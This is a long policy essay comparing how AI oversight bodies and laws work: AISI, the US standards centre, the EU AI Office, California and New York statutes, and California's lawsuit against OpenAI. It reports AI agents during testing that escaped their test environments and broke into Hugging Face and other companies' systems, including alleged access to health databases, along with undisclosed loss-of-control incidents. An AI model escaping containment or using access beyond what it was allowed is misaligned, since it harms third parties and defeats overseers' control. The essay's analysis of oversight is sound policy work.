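The regulator then became a bottleneck. It was supposed to decide applications for new high-rises within 12 weeks, but developers commonly waited at least twice as long. Unlike AI developers under Representative Gottheimer's bill, they couldn't go ahead when the deadline passed. The regulator had to assemble a team of specialists in structures, fire safety and building control for each application, and there were too few of them. Officials also said that many applications were incomplete, while developers said the regulator hadn't explained clearly enough what it wanted. Both can be true when a regime is new, because neither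 side has experience with it.

Ministers had put the new regulator inside the Health and Safety Executive, an established safety agency, which is roughly what opponents of new agencies recommend. It still developed a backlog, so the delays don't simply count against dedicated agencies. In January 2026, the government moved the regulator into a separate body. Having a new task and too few specialists seems to have mattered more than which body housed the regulator.

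### What successful agencies have in common

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States, is probably the best-regarded body of this general kind. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1974, the same year it split the Atomic Energy Commission. The reasoning was similar, because investigators sometimes need to say that the department's own aviation regulators made a mistake.

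The Board has the unusually clear job of finding out why accidents happen and recommending changes. It doesn't write rules, issue licences or fine anyone. It can demand evidence, and the Transportation Department must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days, though it can reject them. This role is close to that of an audit office in Bovens's account of accountability.

Some of the Board's success comes from never having to do the hardest job, which is approving planes. It therefore can't create a backlog of approvals or ban a safe plane out of excessive caution. The Board also has wreckage and flight recorders to examine, while an agency that reviews frontier models would have to predict what they might do. Manufacturers, airlines and the aviation regulator share the credit for safer flying. The Board's record is good evidence for an independent investigator of AI incidents,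 but it provides little evidence about whether an agency should license models.

Comparing the Board with the cases that went worse suggests three features worth copying. First, the Board investigates but doesn't promote an industry, while the Minerals Management Service and the Atomic Energy Commission had to do both. Second, others have to respond to its findings. Third, nobody has to wait for its permission, so it can take its time, whereas the Building Safety Regulator started issuing approvals before it had enough staff to review applications. Only the first has much statistical support, from Carrigan's scores. The other two are inferences from a handful of cases.

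### New and existing agencies with the same job

A fair test would give the same job to a new agency and an old one and compare the results. The closest example in finance is the Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Critics said the Federal Reserve had neglected both bank supervision and consumer protection because it focused mostly on monetary policy, and Congress chose a different remedy for each.

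Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve and created a new vice chairman to give that work more weight. The Fed's defenders, including its former chairman Paul Volcker, had argued that its expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks, and that close contact with banks helped it set monetary policy. But Congress moved consumer protection to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which drew on the Federal Reserve's own income. According to Carrigan, the Bureau had an operating budget of $356 million just over a year after its creation, so a new agency can get money quickly when Congress has arranged a source for it.

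Supervision and consumer protection are different jobs, so even a complete record of both would not show whether an existing agency or a new one was the better remedy. The comparison does show that this choice can be made separately for each task. The Fed's defenders had a good argument about supervision, because the same information was useful for both supervision and monetary policy. The argument was weaker for consumer protection, which several agencies had each treated as secondary to their main work.

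The same debate produced a warning for the SAFE AI draft, which relies on government evaluators inside AI companies. Several officials worked on site at Lehman Brothers before it collapsed in 2008. Congressman Spencer Bachus, citing the bankruptcy examiner's report, noted that neither the New York Federal Reserve Bank nor the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped Lehman from using accounting tricks to hide its debt. Working on site gives officials a chance to learn what a company is doing, but they still have to recognise a trick and have superiors who will act on it.

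### Why the record is hard to read

All of these cases are atypical. Governments often create regulators after a disaster, in industries where safety is difficult and the public is angry. A new agency in such a field may perform worse than an old agency in an easier one, even if it is run just as well. Carrigan adds that people overestimate how common something is when the examples are memorable, and that news coverage makes this worse. Far more people remember Deepwater Horizon than know of a regulator that has done adequate work for decades.

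He therefore scored nearly every federal agency instead of collecting cases of disaster. Mixed regulators still scored worse, and that finding is more trustworthy than any individual case. Nobody has yet scored new safety regulators as a group this way, so the general claim that they tend to fail goes beyond what these studies show.

Selection effects can also make new agencies look more effective than they are. If a government creates one straight after a catastrophe, the next few years will probably be quieter whatever the agency does, because catastrophes are rare. An industry with a 2% chance of a major disaster each year has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. If a new regulator halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to about 90%. Ten quiet years would be likely either way, so they would be very weak evidence that the regulator was working.

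Waiting to count disasters would be a bad way to judge whether an AI agency is working. Some problems would show much sooner, such as unfilled technical posts, missed deadlines, or developers ignoring its orders without consequence. The Building Safety Regulator's backlog was visible within its first two years of approving buildings, long before anyone could say whether it had made high-rises safer.

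## How the AI institutes and offices created since 2023 have performed

Early signs of trouble, such as too few experts or developers ignoring requests, should already be visible in the AI bodies that governments have set up since 2023. The three most important are the US centre (which has had three names so far), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the European Union's AI Office. People often compare them because they belong to the same international network. But only the AI Office can fine developers, so it makes little sense to criticise the other two for never issuing a fine.

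| | US centre | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | November 2023 | November 2023 | 2024 |
| Legal basis | Executive decision, without authorisation from Congress | Executive decision, without statutory powers over developers | EU AI Act |
| Money and staff | About $10 million a year | About $80 million a year, with another £120 million promised | 38 staff added in 2026 |
| Access to models | Developers agree to it | Developers agree to it | The Office can demand it |
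| Largest fine | None | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The US centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute just after the president signed an executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. Congress never authorised the institute in law, so when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, no statute required the Commerce Department to keep it open. That left it in a weak position. Lewis found that agencies without a statute behind them were terminated more often than those with one.

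The Commerce Department kept the US AI Safety Institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre would help companies write voluntary standards, sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, and look for backdoors in foreign AI systems.

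CAISI produced useful work under this mandate. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less secure than American ones. The same month, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

OpenAI made a change because of CAISI without being legally required to, but it had every reason to fix a flaw that could have let attackers take over its customers' sessions. A company choosing between heeding a warning and going ahead with a profitable launch would face a much harder decision, and CAISI could only advise it.

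The centre's small budget limits it further. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of what AISI gets, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If good AI engineers cost $1 million a year, as Thomas says, the whole budget would pay for ten of them. A 2026 proposal would raise the budget to $100 million a year, more than AISI's present budget, but the money alone wouldn't give the centre any power over developers.

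In 2026 the centre moved closer to the White House. In late September Trump ordered federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, and in October the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Lutnick had already invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason.

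The centre now takes part in the administration's system for testing frontier models before release. That probably gives it more influence than it had in 2025, because developers find it harder to refuse the White House than a standards body. But the influence comes from the president's interest in the subject and could disappear with it. The centre is also small, and it is losing experienced managers to the White House. It has already been renamed twice, and if the rest of it moved to the White House too, it would nearly count as terminated under Lewis's definition.

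### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI started the same month as its American counterpart, when Rishi Sunak's government turned a temporary taskforce into an institute. It too changed its name in 2025, from "Safety" to "Security". In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government moved it from the technology department, which he was abolishing, to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its basic job of testing advanced models survived these changes much better than the US centre's did.

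It also has far more resources. The AP comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical staff into government even though it pays less than companies. This is some evidence that a public body can hire AI experts, but a research institute may find it easier than a regulator would, because researchers get to do interesting experiments and don't have to process applications.

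Several other national institutes, including the American one, also use Inspect, AISI's free testing framework. Sharing a framework makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test, a modest but practical step towards the settled science of assessment that Nguyen and colleagues say is missing.

AISI's most striking evaluation came out on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building a simulated company network to test models' hacking ability, and expected the test to stay difficult for some time. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the test the first time AISI used it, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). They succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time.

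Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats about this result, including that the models' safeguards were switched off and that no human defenders were trying to stop them. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI said that better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance might have improved the models' performance, so the test could understate what a skilled attacker would manage.

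AISI also advises ministers directly. In late November its directors sent the prime minister a letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee the next day. AISI thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

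### Whether AISI has changed a release

AISI has probably changed what some developers released. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that it found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Some could reportedly have helped people develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. Such fixes make a model safer even if they don't delay its release.

Evidence that AISI has delayed a release is much harder to find. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale about two weeks before AISI published its hacking results. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had tighter safeguards against helping with high-risk hacking. OpenAI also required extra security checks before giving users broader access.

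AISI's test may have led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to do so and doesn't seem to have said which mattered. Finding out would require comparing the company's release plans from before and after it saw AISI's results, and neither plan is public. AISI's influence on developers is therefore hard to measure even when it exists.

AISI's August 2026 report on agents that took unauthorised actions also gave governments and developers a better idea of what can go wrong during tests, but no public evidence connects it to a postponed model.

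The December results had a clearer effect on potential victims. The NCSC told British organisations to disconnect systems that didn't need the internet and to redo their risk assessments, warning that any from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Hospitals that follow this sensible advice will be safer, but they will still have to adapt to whatever developers decide to release.

### What AISI can't do without legal powers

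AISI can't make a developer hand over a model. This limit mattered less for most of its existence, because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test models before release. In September 2026, that arrangement partly broke down.

Early that month AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute hadn't received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to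 Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

AISI regained access after 17 days. By then, the models launched on 22 September had been available to customers for more than two weeks, and criminals could have found any serious flaw in them before AISI did.

De Zoete's defence was that AISI could still test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry, including GPT-6 Astra before its release. This is a good answer if the aim is to learn how fast AI is improving, because rival developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months of each other, so missing one model may not matter much. But each company designs safeguards for its own products, so AISI would learn very little about whether Anthropic's safeguards work by testing OpenAI's.

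Voluntary access has advantages. A developer may speak more freely to researchers who can't fine it, much as a pilot may be more candid with an accident investigator than with a prosecutor. AISI also gets access without a legal dispute over each request. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid annoying them. AISI's record doesn't show that it has held back criticism, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it had.

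Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on its special relationships with frontier developers. They suggest that it help build a market of trustworthy British assessors and do more research on ways to verify claims about AI development. Both ideas would keep AISI useful if it lost access to models again, but they wouldn't help it discover a dangerous flaw in a model that a developer refused to share.

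A legal power would help more, but it wouldn't have completely solved the problem in September. If British law had required Anthropic to give AISI the model while the White House was asking it not to, Anthropic would have had to refuse one government, and its headquarters, staff and most important regulators are in the United States. Britain could threaten to keep the model off its market, but ministers who want businesses to use the best AI might hesitate to follow through.

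In November, 10 Downing Street said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries. Developers still have no duty to let AISI apply those standards to their models. The inspection clause the government proposed for its cyber security bill in October could change this if Parliament passes it and ministers use it.

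### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It started in 2024 but couldn't enforce those rules until 2 August 2026, so developers had more than two years to work with the office before it could punish them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of these developers, describes its approach in that period as very cooperative.

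The Act requires developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. To check compliance, the Office can ask for documents and interview employees, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. If this doesn't produce enough information, the Office can test the model. It can ask the developer to make changes if it finds a breach or a serious risk.

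The maximum fine for a developer is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while a start-up with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The rule is proportionally much harsher on small companies, although the Office could choose a smaller fine.

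In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until a company can prove compliance could hurt the company more than a one-time fine.

The Office moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information less than a month after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's law firm commentary, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August. One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations, and how they monitor models already in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that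 hadn't published proper summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the Office.

Commentators disagree a little about how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls requests for information legally binding, but says a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems, as long as any answer it gives is accurate. Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". They were probably stronger than that title suggests, because they concerned models, and the AI Act lets the Commission fine a model developer that fails to comply with a request.

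In October the Office took up that summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. They handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the Office had sent requests to leading developers but didn't name them.

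If the report is right, it shows the difference that legal powers can make. AISI could only have accepted the documents or asked for more, whereas the Office could require more. Some lawyers argue, though, that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover what happens during testing.

As far as is publicly known, the Office hasn't fined a model developer or ordered one to withdraw a model, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. The Office waited more than two years for its powers and started using them within about three weeks, so most of the delay came from writing and phasing in the law. Supporters of a new American regulator should expect a similar delay.

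The Office may find the next stage, testing frontier models, harder than reading documents. Lawyers and some technical staff can read documents, but testing requires the kind of engineers that AISI has spent three years recruiting. The Office added 38 people in 2026 and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. If it can't run better tests than the developer's own and has to rely on those, its power to examine models will be much less useful than it appears.

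### Frontier models and people already harmed

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) argues that AI safety institutes study what frontier models might do and ignore systems that already make decisions about people. It says the institutes have no mandate to monitor systems after deployment, measure their effects on the public, or hold anyone to account for harm that has already happened.

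One audit covered a system that a Latin American government used to predict which children were at risk of abuse or neglect. The system scored 3.9 million children, and the auditors found that in practice it mostly detected poverty. They delivered their report in March 2020, but nobody has ever released it. The auditors also found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms.

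A better test for hacking ability would not have helped those children. In richer countries, courts, journalists and sector regulators can catch some of these problems, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that in much of the world a frontier-focused institute may be the only oversight body. A government that can fund only one AI body could reasonably decide that auditing its own welfare software is more urgent than testing American chatbots.

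Defenders of the institutes usually reply that governments founded them to measure and advise on new risks. AISI describes its work as research on the capabilities and effects of advanced AI and on ways to reduce the risks. If it also had to investigate complaints about hiring software, it would need different staff, and its best engineers might spend less time on the models that only they can test. Equality and data-protection regulators already know far more about discrimination than AISI does.

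That reply is fair to the institutes, but it doesn't help the people harmed unless another body does the work. It is also a good reason not to call an institute a complete system of oversight.

The criticism is also too broad in places. AISI has studied effects on the public as well as possible future disasters, including how chatbots persuade people and how many Britons use them for emotional support. The EU's AI Office has a mandate to look at deployed AI, at least when a frontier developer made the product. It asks developers how they monitor models already on the market, and it can oversee some AI systems built on those models.

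Even in the EU, though, a person harmed by a model has limited ways to complain. The Office has a tool for public complaints about AI systems, but it does not cover alleged breaches of model developers' duties. Companies that build products on a model can report those breaches, and people who work with a developer can do so anonymously. The patient in the hospital case would have to rely on one of them to report a breach.

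### Failure and missing powers

Calling an agency a failure implies that it could have done better with the powers and money it had. If a developer launches a model without letting AISI test it, AISI had no rule to enforce, and the ministers and legislators who chose a voluntary system are responsible. An agency that can demand the tests, learns of a serious danger and still does nothing has failed.

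AISI was never made a regulator, but it has done its actual job well. It hired good people, found flaws that developers fixed, and warned ministers about capabilities that had surprised even its own staff. Its main weakness, which better management can't fix, is that others can easily interrupt its oversight, as the 17 days without access showed. Its success therefore doesn't prove that voluntary oversight works.

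The US centre has never been a regulator either, so it can't have failed as one. It has been less successful than AISI even as an adviser, but it has had about an eighth of the money and been renamed twice, and Lutnick gave it a mission that treated regulation as something to resist. Its history is better evidence of the danger of building an institution on executive orders than of whether the government can assess frontier models.

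Of the three, only the AI Office could be called a "failed agency", and it is too early to call it one. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic should be a reasonable first test. If the companies' answers are again inadequate and the Office neither examines the models nor imposes a penalty, critics will be able to say that it had strong powers and didn't use them.

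## Whether existing laws and authorities reach AI developers

Few governments have powers like the AI Office's. Most rely on laws and regulators that predate frontier models, and it isn't clear that a bank supervisor or a consumer-protection statute can hold a developer to account. A survey of twenty jurisdictions helps show the size of this gap. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder test of existing laws and regulators, because Congress had passed no law on frontier developers at the time.

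### How twenty governments cover general-purpose AI

Schwab and colleagues carried out their survey between 8 June and 30 July 2026. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for four kinds of rule on general-purpose AI: duties to assess severe risks, ways of testing models or checking claims about them, bans, and duties to report serious incidents. They read the original texts instead of summaries. When a full search turned up nothing, they recorded that as a finding, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

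The 101 relevant documents identified contain 382 provisions, of which only 85 (22%) are binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none.

The documents name 144 bodies with some role in governing AI, and 113 of them existed before they took on that role. Only nine are counted as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, AISI and four other institutes, can't enforce anything.

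None of the twenty jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer, and many have chosen to regulate how banks, courts and public agencies use AI, which they can control. Schwab and colleagues therefore warn against reading this as a failed attempt to govern models. Governments can also exert more pressure than the legal form of their rules suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignored its central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence.

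That is a fair defence of rules for the users of AI, but those rules give officials little power over developers. The UK has 12 binding provisions, more than anywhere except the EU and Brazil, but none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

Older reporting rules also cover only the harms legislators had in mind when they wrote them, such as fraud or leaks of personal data. A model failure that causes neither might not have to be reported to anyone, however serious it is. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample currently has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

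According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings list an article of South Korea's AI law that does. So at most two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a duty.

A bigger limitation is that the survey deliberately left out most ordinary law. It counted rules aimed at general-purpose AI and excluded court decisions and rules that apply to such AI only incidentally. If it had covered California, it would have counted the state's law on frontier developers but probably not its much older law on unfair business practices, which California has used against OpenAI.

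### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties. SB 53 relies much more on disclosure, as does New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December.

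The heaviest duties in both laws apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Developer publishes its approach to severe risks | Developer publishes its measures "in detail" |
| New models | Developer publishes a report on each | Developer publishes a report on each |
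| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or sooner if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Illinois has a frontier-safety law too, SB 315, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would partly displace all three.

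The bill the New York legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In negotiations with Governor Hochul, legislators gave up the ban and accepted maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Under the final law, a covered developer that learned its model could break into hospital networks would have to summarise its risk assessment but could still release the model.

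New York's new office is a compromise between a dedicated agency and reliance on existing regulators. It will have its own duties and be funded by fees from developers, but it will sit inside a department that already supervises financial firms. That should spare it some of the work of building a regulator from nothing, though it may still lack specialists, as the Building Safety Regulator did despite its established parent. The office will receive incident reports and oversee compliance, while the attorney general will take violations to court. It will start publishing annual reports in 2028, so nobody will be able to judge it properly until at least then.

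A more immediate problem is that these laws define incidents narrowly. Under the RAISE Act, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside an evaluation and increases catastrophic risk. California's definition is similar. If a model escaped from a safety test and hacked another company without hurting anybody, the developer could reasonably argue that it didn't have to report anything.

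Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found two gaps, both of which turned out to matter in 2026. Neither law requires developers to report near misses, and neither has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

### The attack on Hugging Face, date by date

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the news emerged that month. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) covers much of what happened afterwards.

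| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents escape a test environment and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its agents did it |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three companies during tests |
| 31 July | Watchdog groups and experts ask Congress to investigate the OpenAI incident |
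| August | A coalition of 15 states demands answers from OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report on the incident |
| September | California opens a formal investigation |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

California says in its complaint that about 700 agents were involved and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. The recorded activity Hilbert describes lasted four and a half days, perhaps because the agents were active before they reached Hugging Face.

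Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the breach before the developer did. Lau and colleagues also mention that Hugging Face contained the breach with the help of GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The first effective response therefore came from the victim itself, and no regulator was involved.

It is less clear when OpenAI should have known. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. If he is right, OpenAI had warning signs for longer than the five days between the two companies' announcements.

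The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but didn't affect its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected customer data, presumably that of its own customers. According to Lau and colleagues, Reuters later reported that the agents had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

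OpenAI told the European Commission about the attack before it told the public, but American states were still asking for basic facts in August. According to City & State PA (2026), Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined the 15 states calling for more transparency.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's statement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the company was still testing it. This may just be loose wording, but it is unfortunate because many legal duties begin only when a developer releases a model, and this attack happened before release.

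### When agents reach a government health database

Bonta's office says that OpenAI and others have since found similar attacks on targets besides Hugging Face, including unauthorised access to government databases that held sensitive health information (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). No court has tested that allegation.

Most rich countries already have privacy regulators and rules on data breaches, so health data should be an easier case for existing law, but those rules mostly bind the organisation that holds the data. If a developer's agents got into a health department's records, the department would have to explain why its security failed, while the developer might not have to explain anything. The investigation in the earlier hospital example stopped at the hospital in the same way.

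Schwab and colleagues found 45 provisions on general-purpose AI in Australia, more than in any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but the binding ones apply only to particular sectors. The provision on having a way to report serious incidents is guidance, which developers can ignore. If an American company's AI agents got into an Australian health database during a test, Australian officials would probably have to detect the intrusion themselves or rely on the company to tell them.

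Even a cooperative developer might inform its own government and the database's operator but not the privacy regulator, or report each intrusion to a different country. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions has a body responsible for combining such reports. A series of small intrusions could therefore look like unrelated accidents to everyone except the developer.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

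Bonta has made the most forceful official response so far. His September investigation concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

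He relies on two kinds of law not written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public-nuisance law, normally used against things like pollution or blocked roads, lets the state act against interference with rights that a whole community shares.

The deception argument is the more familiar one. OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, and Bonta says that this was untrue. The weakness of this approach is that it punishes a broken promise about safety rather than the danger itself, so a company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, which the state can treat as a promise and enforce if the company ignores it. SB 53 could also enter the case more directly, since a business practice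 that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

The nuisance argument is more ambitious because the attack mainly harmed one company, and the state has to persuade a court that OpenAI's testing endangers the public. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state argues in its complaint that a future loss of control could threaten any product or service that depends on a computer system or the internet. That may well be true, but a judge could reasonably hesitate to order changes across a company's research to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet.

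### What the investigation found out

Bonta's most important allegation, according to Xinhua, is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

This is good evidence that an existing office can learn things that voluntary disclosure leaves out, but also that the office could learn little quickly. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company still hadn't answered his office's detailed questions about the incidents. The office was asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

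OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem. It has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The independent report is useful, but OpenAI chose who would write it, and the attorney general cannot tell from the report alone what the investigators weren't shown.

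Pusateri also complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic's models had hacked three companies. Lau and colleagues report that this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. An agency could write a single standard for all the labs, whereas a lawsuit against one company doesn't set a rule for the others, although they will probably read the complaint carefully.

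### What the state can win

Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted each misled customer, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. How much the law deters developers therefore depends heavily on how a judge counts violations.

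The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and return any money it obtained improperly. These amounts would be hard to calculate because an experimental model still being tested had no sales of its own.

Court orders could matter more than money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. That would be close to what a regulator does, but a judge without technical staff would have to decide whether the testing environments were secure enough.

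California has another source of leverage that other states lack, a binding agreement with OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta signed it when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and in it OpenAI made security commitments, including a committee to review each model's safety, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement exists because OpenAI wanted to change its non-profit structure, so it doesn't help with developers that were ordinary companies from the start.

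Other states are also using consumer law, though mostly for different harms. At least eight had already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice or encourages self-harm, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says the company also suppressed internal safety warnings. Florida is suing Sam Altman personally as well.

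These cases weaken the claim that existing law doesn't reach developers. Yet the people bringing them don't seem to think existing law is enough. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general urged Congress to immediately regulate large AI models and their developers. In late 2025 he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", so even an enforcer with broad powers and a large legal staff felt it needed more expertise.

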